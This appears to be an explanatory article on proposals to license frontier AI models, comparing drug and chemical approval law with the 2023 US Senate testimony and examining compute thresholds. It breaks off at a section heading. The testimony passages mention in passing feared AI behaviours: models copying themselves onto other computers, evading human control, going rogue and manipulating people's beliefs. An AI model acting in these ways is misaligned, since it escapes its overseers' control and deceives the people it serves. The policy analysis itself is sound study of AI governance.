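# Licensing Frontier AI: Proposals That Make Developers Prove Safety Before Release

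## What licensing is and what it means to reverse the burden of proof

Frontier AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation that would require companies to get a government's permission to train or release the most capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, though definitions vary and some writers object to the term altogether. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses it for general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced systems", so a model stops being a frontier model once newer ones overtake it. US senators, AI companies and researchers took up the idea of licensing in 2023. Supporters and opponents often describe it as reversing the burden of proof, because the developer would have to show that a model is safe, whereas ordinarily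 the government would have to show that it is dangerous.

Ordinarily, a firm may make and sell a new product without asking anyone for permission. If the product hurts people, a regulator or an injured customer can act afterward by showing the harm. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for regulating frontier models, said that any firm in the United States could at that time legally train an AI model of any size, at any level of risk. Negligence law still applied, but only in that the firm might have to pay damages later.

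### Licenses and their neighbors

A license is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. It can cover a person or company, as a medical license does, or a single product. Approval before release is a license for the product, so a developer needs a regulator's consent before deploying each model. *Certified Safe* calls this approval regulation and specifies in its definition that approval is based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. The American precedents for approval regulation are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies types of aircraft.

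Under licensing, an activity is illegal until an applicant presents good enough evidence to get approval. People often confuse licensing with other instruments that involve much of the same paperwork. Under a notification rule, a firm tells the regulator what it is about to do and may proceed unless the regulator steps in. Under registration, a firm may proceed once it has filed properly, and no official has to judge the product safe. An audit is an outside examination that ends in a finding, and another rule has to determine whether a bad finding stops anything. Liability leaves the firm free to act but makes it pay for harm afterward. A ban makes the activity illegal whatever evidence the firm presents.

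A statute's wording does not reliably show whether it requires a license or only a notification. If officials may reject a "registration" for weak evidence, it is in effect a license. An "application" that takes effect without official approval is in effect a notification.

### Three questions inside the burden of proof

The burden of proof combines two burdens that usually fall on the same party. The burden of production is the duty to produce evidence, and the burden of persuasion means that the party loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is separate and sets how strong the evidence must be. A criminal prosecutor and the plaintiff in an ordinary civil suit both carry the burden of proof, but the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the plaintiff need only show that the claim is more likely true than not.

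"Reversing the burden of proof" can therefore mean quite different reforms. Suppose a developer tests whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. Some tests find little help, others find more, and experts disagree about what the results show. If the law only requires developers to test and report, this developer has complied and may release the model. If the law also counts doubt against the developer, it cannot release the model until there is better evidence. Whether this much disagreement counts as doubt depends on the standard of proof. A high enough standard would amount to a ban that legislators never voted for, and a low enough one would make licensing little more than registration.

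### Drugs: from silence to approval

Before 1938, American drug makers worked under the permissive rule. In 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep infections. The company checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance, then shipped it around the country. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people had died by the time the FDA recovered the remaining stock, as *Certified Safe* recounts.

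Congress responded with the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938). Section 505 prohibited interstate sale of a new drug unless an application for it was in effect. The maker had to supply the evidence by including full reports of its investigations into the drug's safety. The Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then housed the FDA, had to refuse an application if the tests were inadequate, if the results did "not show that such drug is safe", or if he had "insufficient information" to decide. Going by those clauses alone, doubt about a drug's safety counted against the maker from 1938 onward.

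The timing clause undid much of this. An application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing unless the Secretary postponed it in writing, to the 180th day at most. He could refuse an application only before it took effect, and only after notifying the maker and offering a hearing. If officials were too busy to act in time, the drug could go on sale despite any doubts they had. Once the application took effect, the burden of proof fell entirely on the government, because to suspend it on safety grounds the Secretary had to find that experience or new tests "show that such drug is unsafe".

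The 1938 act could still stop a drug, but in the case of thalidomide this depended on one persistent reviewer. Doctors elsewhere widely prescribed the sedative for morning sickness, and Clarke notes in *50 Years*, an FDA anniversary article, that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. Frances Kelsey, a recent hire at the FDA, handled the US application. She found the safety data incomplete and kept asking for more, despite pressure from the company to stop objecting. According to an official FDA history, the act let drug officials delay an application this way or formally refuse it. By late 1961, according to Global Health NOW, the company had withdrawn the application because the drug's link to severe birth defects had become clear.

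The *Drug Amendments of 1962* changed what happens when the FDA does nothing. A new drug now needed approval, and the FDA had 180 days, or longer if the applicant agreed, either to approve the application or to offer the maker a hearing. Even if that deadline passes, selling the drug is illegal until the FDA approves it. *Certified Safe* uses the phrase "180 days-to-deny," which wrongly makes the amendment sound like a longer version of the 1938 deadline. The current rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, still include a sixty-day step, but the FDA uses it only to decide whether an application is complete enough to review.

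The amendments also required makers to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to prove its effectiveness with "substantial evidence". Congress defined this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effects stated on its label. This standard of proof specifies a kind of evidence instead of a probability. In one dispute that reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the maker of products containing citrus bioflavonoid had submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies, and the FDA withdrew its applications without having to prove that the products were useless.

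A less famous change let the FDA withdraw approval of a drug already on the market when new evidence, taken together with the old, showed that the drug "is not shown to be safe". The maker therefore also had the burden of proof when new doubts arose about an approved drug. Economists have argued ever since about how many useful drugs the stricter rules delayed or prevented.

### Chemicals: "no data, no market" and its limits

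For industrial chemicals, Congress made nearly the opposite choice. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over chemicals that other laws, such as those on drugs and pesticides, did not cover. Until it was amended in 2016, the act required a company to notify the EPA before making a new chemical and to submit any health and safety data it already had. It did not require the company to produce new data, so a company that had never looked for hazards had no data to submit. *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites an EPA estimate that only about 15 percent of these notices included health and safety data.

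The EPA had to issue a rule to require tests on a chemical already in use. It first had to find that existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical either might present an unreasonable risk or involved substantial production and exposure. Officials told GAO that finishing such a rule could take two to ten years. The EPA had required tests on about 200 existing chemicals since it began reviewing chemicals in 1979, when some 62,000 were already in commerce. In congressional testimony, the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, described this as a strong "presumption of innocence" for chemicals and called the result a Catch-22. That slightly overstates the problem, since heavy exposure could justify a test rule without any evidence of toxicity, but the EPA did often need information about a chemical before it could require more.

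New chemicals got stricter treatment. The EPA could restrict one if there was too little information for a reasoned evaluation and the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. A lack of information could therefore help justify restricting a company's chemical, but the agency had to make the case for doing so. GAO reported in an earlier study that, by June 2005, the EPA's reviews had led to some action to reduce risk for over 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals.

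The record on existing chemicals is much thinner. To restrict one, the EPA had to establish a reasonable basis for concluding that it presented an unreasonable risk, and then choose the least burdensome adequate remedy. In 2009 GAO counted five existing chemicals that the agency had controlled in this way since 1976. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down the agency's 1989 rule phasing out most uses of asbestos, a known human carcinogen, because the rule did not rest on "substantial evidence". The drug amendments use the same phrase. The legal tests differ, since the court was judging the record behind a government rule, but a drug maker needed the evidence to sell its product, whereas the EPA needed it to restrict a chemical.

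The European Union took the other course in *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH (registration, evaluation, authorization and restriction of chemicals). Article 5 is headed "No data, no market". With some exceptions, anyone who makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and supply data, with more data required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. According to GAO, TSCA put the burden of proof on the EPA, while REACH generally put a burden on the companies.

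The regulation makes companies produce the evidence, but it does much less to make them bear the consequences when that evidence is poor. Article 20 requires the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) to check that a registration is complete, and expressly excludes any "assessment of the quality or the adequacy" of the data. Under Article 21, the company may start production three weeks after submission if ECHA has not objected. ECHA staff inspect parts of each dossier by hand, but only to check that the required data are present, according to ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024). A company can therefore submit a weak study, receive a registration number and go to market. ECHA later checks a share of dossiers for compliance, but by then the substance may have been on sale for years. A study from the German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2020), started from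 data indicating that a relevant part of the dossiers did not meet the legal requirements.

REACH registration requires the maker to provide evidence, but if that evidence is inconclusive, the regulator still loses. This makes it closer to the 1938 American drug law than to the 1962 one. In one respect it is looser than both, because even the 1938 law let officials refuse a drug for inadequate tests before anyone sold it.

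Another part of REACH does require a true license, for listed substances of very high concern. Under Article 60, *Granting of authorisations*, the applicant must document that it adequately controls the risk. If it can't, it can get permission only by showing that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, the EU sought to reverse the burden of proof in authorization perhaps more than in any other part of REACH.

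A dispute over two lead-based pigments used in paint for bridges and road markings tested how far that reversal goes. DCC Maastricht applied in 2013 to sell them for six uses. The European Commission granted permission in 2016, on condition that the company's customers report the following year on whether alternatives were available. Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the permission in 2019. The court held that where uncertainties remain about alternatives, the applicant "has not discharged the burden of proof". The environmental law group ClientEarth reads the judgment to mean that the applicant "bears the risk" of inconclusive evidence.

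On appeal, the Commission accepted that the applicant carried the burden of proof but argued that the standard was impossible to meet, because any scientific assessment is uncertain. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021) rejects this reading because the lower court had not demanded "absolute certainty". According to VATupdate (2021), the judges upheld the finding that the Commission had failed to verify the lack of alternatives. The applicant therefore does not have to prove its case with certainty, but its evidence must do more than leave the question open.

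DCC Maastricht had applied just over eighteen months before the cut-off date of May 2015, so REACH allowed sales to continue without a license until the decision in September 2016. Delay helped the applicant for those sixteen months, much as it had under the 1938 act. REACH allocates the burden in a third way when EU authorities want to restrict a substance outside the authorization system, because the authorities then carry it themselves. According to the European Commission, a member state or ECHA can propose a restriction if it finds risks that are not adequately controlled, and Article 68, *Introducing new and amending current restrictions*, requires an "unacceptable risk".

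### Five questions for any licensing scheme

The word "license" in an AI bill accordingly settles little. Its effect depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Whom does it cover? The 1938 act exempted drugs that experts generally recognized as safe, along with drugs already on sale under the 1906 law with unchanged claims on the label. An AI law needs some line between frontier models and the rest, and a decision about models already in use.
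2. Which act needs permission? With chemicals it may be manufacture, sale or a particular use. With AI it could be training a model, using it inside the company, selling access to it or publishing its parameters.
3. What must the applicant show? "Safe", "adequately controlled" and "worth the risk" are different claims, and a model could pass one and fail another.
4. To what standard? A statute can name a kind of evidence, as the 1962 amendments did, or a degree of confidence, or leave the matter to officials and courts.
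5. What happens if the evidence is unclear? The answer has to cover the review itself, the expiry of any deadline, and the time after release, when new findings may cast doubt on a model that people already use. The 1938 act put the doubt on the maker during the review and on the government from then on.

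## Who proposed licenses in 2023 and what they asked for

Much of the American debate about licensing AI in 2023 took place in one Senate panel, the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. At hearings on May 16, July 25 and September 12, executives and researchers told the panel what they wanted from Congress, and the two senators published their own outline of a law in September. Witnesses who spoke of licenses meant quite different things, and Sam Altman of OpenAI alone described three versions within six weeks.

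### OpenAI's three versions

Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In his opening statement on May 16, he suggested that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above some capability threshold. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the hearing, *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

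Altman gave the fullest version of his proposal when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make. Altman said he would form an agency that licenses "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can revoke the license. He would write safety standards around tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and get out onto other computers, and require a model to pass specific tests before deployment. He would also require audits by outside experts, who could say whether a model met the thresholds, including its percentage score on a given question.

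Under this plan, a developer cannot release a model if it fails the tests or if the developer never ran them. This reverses the burden of proof, but only for dangers the tests cover. A model that is dangerous in some other way passes, and the public bears the risk.

Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed Altman on which models the law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computation that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change over time. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to set but more accurate. When Ossoff insisted on examples, Altman named a model that can manipulate a person's behavior or beliefs and a model that could help create new biological agents. He said startups, individual researchers and open-source developers with less capable models would come under a different framework.

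The manipulation example does not fit easily with what Altman had told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii a little earlier. He said then that licensing was not for "what these models are capable of today" but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost everything. Yet he had already told Hawley that these models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns. It is hard to tell from the hearing whether GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would have needed a license under OpenAI's own plan.

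Altman was also imprecise about which step should need permission. His opening statement covered development and release, and his answer to Kennedy covered deployment. When Hawley asked about a proposed six-month pause in development, Altman said what mattered was standards "that a model needs to pass before training". Regulators can't test a model before it is trained, so under such a rule they would have to assess the developer's earlier models or its precautions.

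Altman's written statement for the same hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was weaker. It asks for "licensing or registration requirements" above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", along with incentives to comply. The aim was to hold companies to safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release and publication of the results. But with registration alone, no official would have to approve a model. Senators who read the statement could easily have understood OpenAI's request differently from those who only heard the testimony.

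After the hearing, Kennedy also asked in writing for a specific list of tests a model has to pass before deployment. Altman's written answers, *Questions for the Record* (2023), dated June 22, contain no such list. Instead, they describe how OpenAI made its own decisions. A safety board gave extra review to models likely to have significantly greater and more novel capabilities than earlier ones. The company set numerical targets for some risks, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs, and used "more holistic and qualitative criteria" for others, such as whether its understanding of the risk had settled at a point "that we believe to be sufficiently safe".

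That is a candid account of how one company worked in 2023, but it is little help to anyone drafting a licensing standard, because the developer is the one who has to be convinced.

In the same answers, Altman supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, and noted that licenses are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Licenses could require developers to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security and safeguards. These are mostly procedural duties, which a company could fulfill even if it found alarming risks. OpenAI later changed its position on licensing altogether.

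### Drug-style review, or rules for particular uses

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a persistent critic of current AI, testified beside Altman and asked for more. He first proposed to Kennedy "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment". He said that if a company is going to introduce something to 100 million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs ...". Kennedy replied that he wasn't sure he agreed. Marcus also wanted a nimble agency that would keep monitoring products after release and could recall them, and public funding for AI safety research.

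Extending the drug comparison, Marcus told Hirono that to get a license, a developer would have to "make a safety case and say why the benefits outweigh the harms", and scientifically qualified outsiders would check whether it had addressed enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, which outside developers had built after OpenAI let ChatGPT connect to other software. The program could reach the internet and access source code. He said an external agency should be able to insist on reassurance about cybersecurity before anyone released a product like that. Under this approach, a developer that couldn't reassure the agency would have to delay release. When a pause came up, he similarly told Hawley that deployment should be held back "until we have good safety cases".

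Marcus thought companies could release a system to a million or ten million people and look for problems, but should not release it to 100 million or a billion without outside review. A threshold based on the number of users suits the harms he spoke about most, such as misinformation and bad medical advice, which grow as more people use a system. It suits weapons much less well, since one user may be enough to cause the harm. He also warned, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, of rules so burdensome that only big companies could meet them, which became a standard objection to licensing itself.

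Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for what the company called precision regulation. Congress would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, and people would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. Companies with high-risk systems would conduct impact assessments, show how the systems performed on tests for bias, and attest that they had done so.

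Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, who had just compared AI models to nuclear power plants, asked her whether the country needed an agency to regulate the technology. She didn't think so. He then asked whether a company should need a license to produce one of these tools, and she answered, "Some of them, potentially, yes." Cory Booker of New Jersey later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency, and she said she absolutely could. But when he asked her to encourage Congress to create one, she spoke only of Congress having the skills and resources to regulate uses of the technology.

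IBM's plan would have left the burden of proof roughly where it was, because a company would produce an assessment and vouch for it without needing an official's approval. Montgomery also spoke approvingly of the European Union's then-draft AI Act, which would ban a few uses as too dangerous. A ban doesn't shift the burden of proof either. Hirono pointed out that people can use the same general-purpose tool to write a joke or to help with election fraud. The developer of such a model can't tell a regulator which of these uses it will be put to.

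### Microsoft and Google

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Microsoft favored having a new agency license highly capable foundation models, its term for the most powerful general-purpose systems. Developers would notify the government before large training runs, assess the risks comprehensively, and have both their own staff and outside experts test a model before release. Microsoft also proposed licensing the data centers that run such models. Its proposal was more specific than anything OpenAI had put in writing and covered more of the process, from training to operation. But like OpenAI, Microsoft mostly listed required steps and did not specify what results would count as safe enough.

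In comments to the Commerce Department in June 2023, Google favored a hub-and-spoke arrangement over a new licensing agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would advise the regulators that already oversee particular sectors. Bank regulators would still oversee how banks use AI, and health regulators would do the same for hospitals. The burden of proof would then vary by sector. An AI product that counted as a medical device might need FDA approval, while a general-purpose chatbot would not need approval from any regulator.

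### July: three researchers and the onus on developers

By the second of these hearings, Blumenthal was counting "a licensing regime for companies" doing high-risk AI development among the standards on which he saw a bipartisan consensus forming, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) for the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press. He called the voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies had announced at the White House four days earlier "unspecific and unenforceable".

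Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the burden of proof plainly on developers. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) argued that products in nuclear power, aviation, drugs and even sandwiches must demonstrably meet specified safety criteria before anyone can deploy or sell them. "It is for the provider to show that their systems meet these criteria," he wrote. "If that's not possible, so be it." A developer therefore could not release a system whose safety remained in doubt, and Russell accepted that some systems might never reach the market.

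Russell conceded that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would "prohibit just those systems that present an existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Instead, he proposed a list of things that no system may do, including copying itself, breaking into other computers, defaming real people and giving guidance on biological or chemical weapons. Meeting these requirements would be necessary for safety but not sufficient. Providers would also need a working way to shut down a system and all its copies.

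His enforcement plan only partly fits the principle. A system that does something on the list has to leave the market immediately, possibly with a fine for the provider. But somebody first has to catch the system doing it, as in regulation where the government bears the burden. After a recall, the company bears the burden. He told the senators that the product would stay off the market until its maker could "demonstrate that it will never do that again", and that a company that couldn't do so might go out of business. Russell doubted that any agency could match the sums going into building AI, and he expected the fear of a recall to push some of that money into understanding how the systems work. He said it would be "no excuse" for developers to object that language models have no notion of truth and so can't reliably avoid the listed behaviors.

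Russell also gave the hearings' clearest example of a standard of proof. He said designers of nuclear plants originally had to show that a design would suffer a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the requirement later became once in a million years, then once in 10 million. Engineers could meet such figures because they understood the materials and the designs. Russell thought AI science was only in the "infant stages" of a comparable understanding, so a similar figure for a language model would have been little more than a guess.

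Licenses are a small part of Russell's testimony. He thought effective regulation would require licensing providers and registering hardware, software and possibly large training runs. In his view this need not be onerous, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits and roughly 50,000 new restaurants still open every year. His boldest suggestion was to build new computers that would run a program only with proof that it was safe. Current computers run any program unless they recognize it as malicious. The change would reverse the burden of proof in the hardware, and it would also constrain people who ignore the law.

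Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal helped pioneer deep learning, the method behind current AI. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told senators that he and many other top researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach broad human-level competence, which they had once thought was decades or even centuries away. At the Senate hearing, he asked for "licenses for people and organizations", with standardized duties to evaluate and mitigate potential harm. This is closer to licensing a doctor than approving a drug, so no official would certify each model.

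Bengio also wanted independent audits and restrictions on systems with unacceptable levels of risk, but he didn't say who would have to show that a risk was unacceptable. He came nearer to proposing approval before release when Blumenthal asked about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. For these, he wanted the government to define what makes a system dangerous and ensure that future models were carefully evaluated before release. He guessed that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of a hundred". He didn't explain how he reached that figure, and it is best read as a sign of how much he thought was at stake.

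Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for a power to block releases but did not call it a license. He said new models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" before public release, and that third parties and government experts on national security should run some of the tests. When Blumenthal asked about safety brakes, Amodei described his proposal as "prior restraint", the legal term for stopping something before it happens. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one did the testing, so long as it started soon.

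Amodei urged Congress to aim to act in 2025 or 2026 because he was worried about biological weapons. Over six months, Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts and found that AI tools could fill in some of the steps in making these weapons that textbooks and search engines leave out, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing steps within two or three years.

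Amodei acknowledged that the tests his proposal relied on were not very good yet. He said it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviors without first releasing it widely, and that if nobody could measure the danger, the regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". The quality of testing also depended on who did it. Blumenthal recalled Amodei telling him about a company that had used graduate students for the sort of biological testing that Anthropic gave to leading experts. Amodei agreed that a law should set qualifications for testers, but thought it more important that regulators be able to change the tests as they learned. He expected some dangerous models to pass anyway, so he also wanted a power to recall them.

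### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework, clause by clause

Hawley was skeptical of licensing at first. In May he complained that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office published a framework under both senators' names, a short outline with five headings that includes both licensing and letting people sue.

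The first clause, on licensing, would require companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)", or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. GPT-4, whose status under OpenAI's plan was unclear, was expressly included. Developers would register information about their models, and their licenses would depend on "maintaining risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance, and adverse incident reporting programs".

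Under the same clause, the oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses and cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider giving state attorneys general enforcement powers as well. The body would also report on technical developments and on economic effects such as job losses. Strong conflict-of-interest rules would apply to its staff to guard against capture.

The liability clause puts Hawley's May suggestion into legal form. Both the oversight body and private citizens could hold a company liable, in court or otherwise, when its models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other legally recognized harms. Congress would make clear that Section 230, which shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. It would also directly prohibit some harms that had already appeared, including sexual deepfakes of real people,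 AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference. In all these cases, the burden would remain on whoever brings the case to show the harm or violation afterward.

To protect national security, Congress would use export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that grossly violate human rights. These restrictions would depend on the buyer's nationality or conduct.

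Under the transparency heading, developers would have to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the model. Users would have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, and providers would watermark deepfakes or label them by other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents.

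The last clause protects consumers and children. Companies using AI for consequential decisions would have to give notice, especially when a decision goes against someone, and allow human review. Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data, and strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

No clause requires a model to reach a set level of safety or blocks a release after a bad test result. The outline uses the word "safety" twice, once in requiring developers to disclose information about it and once in requiring companies that deploy AI in high-risk situations to have "safety brakes", which here include notice and human review. The body's power to audit applicants suggests that it could reject some of them. Going by the listed conditions, though, it would do so because a program was missing or a sham, and a company with an excellent testing program could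 qualify even if its model was dangerous.

An outline this short has to leave things out, and Congress or the oversight body could have added a safety standard later. Still, the outline does cover facial recognition and watermarks. Its proposal is closer to registration under the EU's chemicals law, where officials check that a file is complete, than to American drug approval. Later bills went further on some of these points.

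In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony for the September 12 hearing, Microsoft president Smith (2023) called the framework "a strong and positive step towards effectively regulating Artificial Intelligence". The framework's licensing clause required little that Microsoft had not already proposed in its own blueprint.

### A paper that kept licenses in reserve

In October 2023 Bengio, Russell and more than twenty co-authors, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. For the present, they wanted governments to require model registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and to get access to advanced systems before deployment to check them for dangerous capabilities. For exceptionally capable future models, such as ones that could evade human control, they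 wanted governments to be prepared to license development, and to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared, until adequate protections were ready.

Although Russell signed this proposal, it is more cautious than his testimony. Under its measures for the present, a regulator looks for danger and acts on what it finds. The developer bears the burden of proof only at the later stage, when a halt would last until protections were in place. The authors did not say what evidence would show that they were.

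### The five questions put to each proposal

| Proposal | Whom or what does it cover? | Which act needs permission? | What must the developer show? | To what standard? | What if the evidence is unclear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's plan at the May hearing | Models above a capability or compute threshold | Release, perhaps training | Passing results on specific tests | Pass marks, with no figures | No release, for the dangers under test |
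| Altman's written request | Models above a capability threshold | Development and release, by license or registration | Internal and external testing | None given | Not addressed |
| Altman's June answers | The most capable future models | Not settled | Risk assessments, security and safeguards | "State-of-the-art" for safeguards | Not addressed |
| Marcus | Products for about 100 million users | Wide release | Benefits outweigh harms | Satisfies outside scientific reviewers | No release |
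| IBM | High-risk uses | Usually none | An impact assessment | The company's own attestation | Use continues |
| Microsoft's blueprint | Highly capable models and their data centers | Development, deployment, running a data center | Risk assessment and testing | None given | Not addressed |
| Google | Uses within each sector | Nothing new | Whatever the sector's regulator requires | Varies | Varies |
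| Russell | All AI systems, plus licenses for providers | Release | The system meets specified safety criteria | "Demonstrably" | No release |
| Bengio in July | People and organizations with powerful AI | Holding such systems | Evaluation and mitigation of harm | None given | Not addressed |
| Amodei | New and more powerful models | Public release | Passing results on a battery of tests | "Rigorous", with outside testers | No release, for the dangers under test |
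| Blumenthal-Hawley framework | GPT-4-class models and high-risk uses | Developing such models | Four working programs | None given | Not addressed |
| The October paper | Exceptionally capable future models | Development | Adequate protections | None given | Development can stop |

Under the rules that Marcus and Russell described, the developer in the earlier example, whose tests for help with biological weapons gave mixed results, could not release its model until it had settled the doubt. Theirs are the only two proposals that fully reverse the burden of proof on safety. Under Altman's plan from the hearing, or Amodei's, the outcome would depend on where the regulator had set the pass mark. The model would stay off the market if its results fell below that mark, but if the required tests did not include a biological one, the mixed results would not affect the decision.

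Under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, the same developer could keep its license because it has a testing program and has used it. It could probably also release the model if it disclosed what it found. The result would be much the same under Altman's June answers, Microsoft's blueprint and Bengio's duties for license holders, unless a regulator added a standard that none of them supplied. These proposals shift the burden of proof to the developer, but only on whether it follows the right procedures. Altman's written request is weaker still, since Congress could have met it with registration alone. IBM's and Google's approaches would not have required permission for a general-purpose model.

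The two academics who asked for a full reversal would not have needed a license and did not have to draft a statute. The senators, who did have to draft something, asked for procedures. Lobbying might partly explain their choice, but Russell's admission probably explains more of it. Even if nobody can define a safe model, a legislator can still list the programs that a careful company should have.

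## Which models and which steps would need permission

The reach of a licensing law depends on its trigger, which is the fact about a model or its developer that brings it under the law, and on which step needs permission. A mistake in either choice can leave a dangerous model outside the law, and then nobody has to meet the burden of proof, however strict it is.

### Counting computation

Most proposals apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Computation is counted in operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then multiplying the result by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens therefore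 takes about 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models above that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California kept the number in its frontier AI law, SB 53, and several federal bills have used it since.

A compute threshold has practical advantages. More computation has generally produced more capable models. A developer has to budget for chips before training, so it knows roughly how much computation it will use before there is a model to test. A regulator can check that figure against chip purchases and cloud bills. The rule would also exempt nearly everyone, since few organizations can afford training runs above the threshold.

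*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the best-known academic case for licensing, suggested looking for models built with a very large amount of computation as "an initial way" to identify those that might be dangerous. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. They warned that better data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art models, and that their definition was not precise enough for a regulation.

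Anthropic has since published data that show how serious that warning was. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, appeared on December 4, 2026, and covers its models going back several years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, which adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. If the United States had required licenses above 10²⁶ operations that year, most new Claude models would not have needed one.

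"Most" allows exceptions, and those may be the most important models. Vladimir Nesov replied to that post that Anthropic's strongest released models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶. This is an outsider's inference, but if he is right, the threshold would have covered the strongest models and missed those just below them.

On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this meant rules should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently.

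Cutting the threshold tenfold would help for a while. Suppose better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* each year. To keep covering that capability, a threshold of *T* has to fall to *T*/*gᵗ* after *t* years. A single tenfold cut therefore works for log 10 / log *g* years, or about two years if *g* is 3 and about fifteen months if *g* is 6. After that, a developer could again build the same model without a license.

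People want the compute threshold to serve two conflicting aims. If it is meant to cover only the most advanced models, it should rise as companies build bigger ones, but if it is meant to cover every model that could, say, help a novice make a biological weapon, it should fall as training gets cheaper. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, seems to address only the first aim. It would let an official "increase" the threshold by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which mentions no power to lower it.

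### Capability, company size and use

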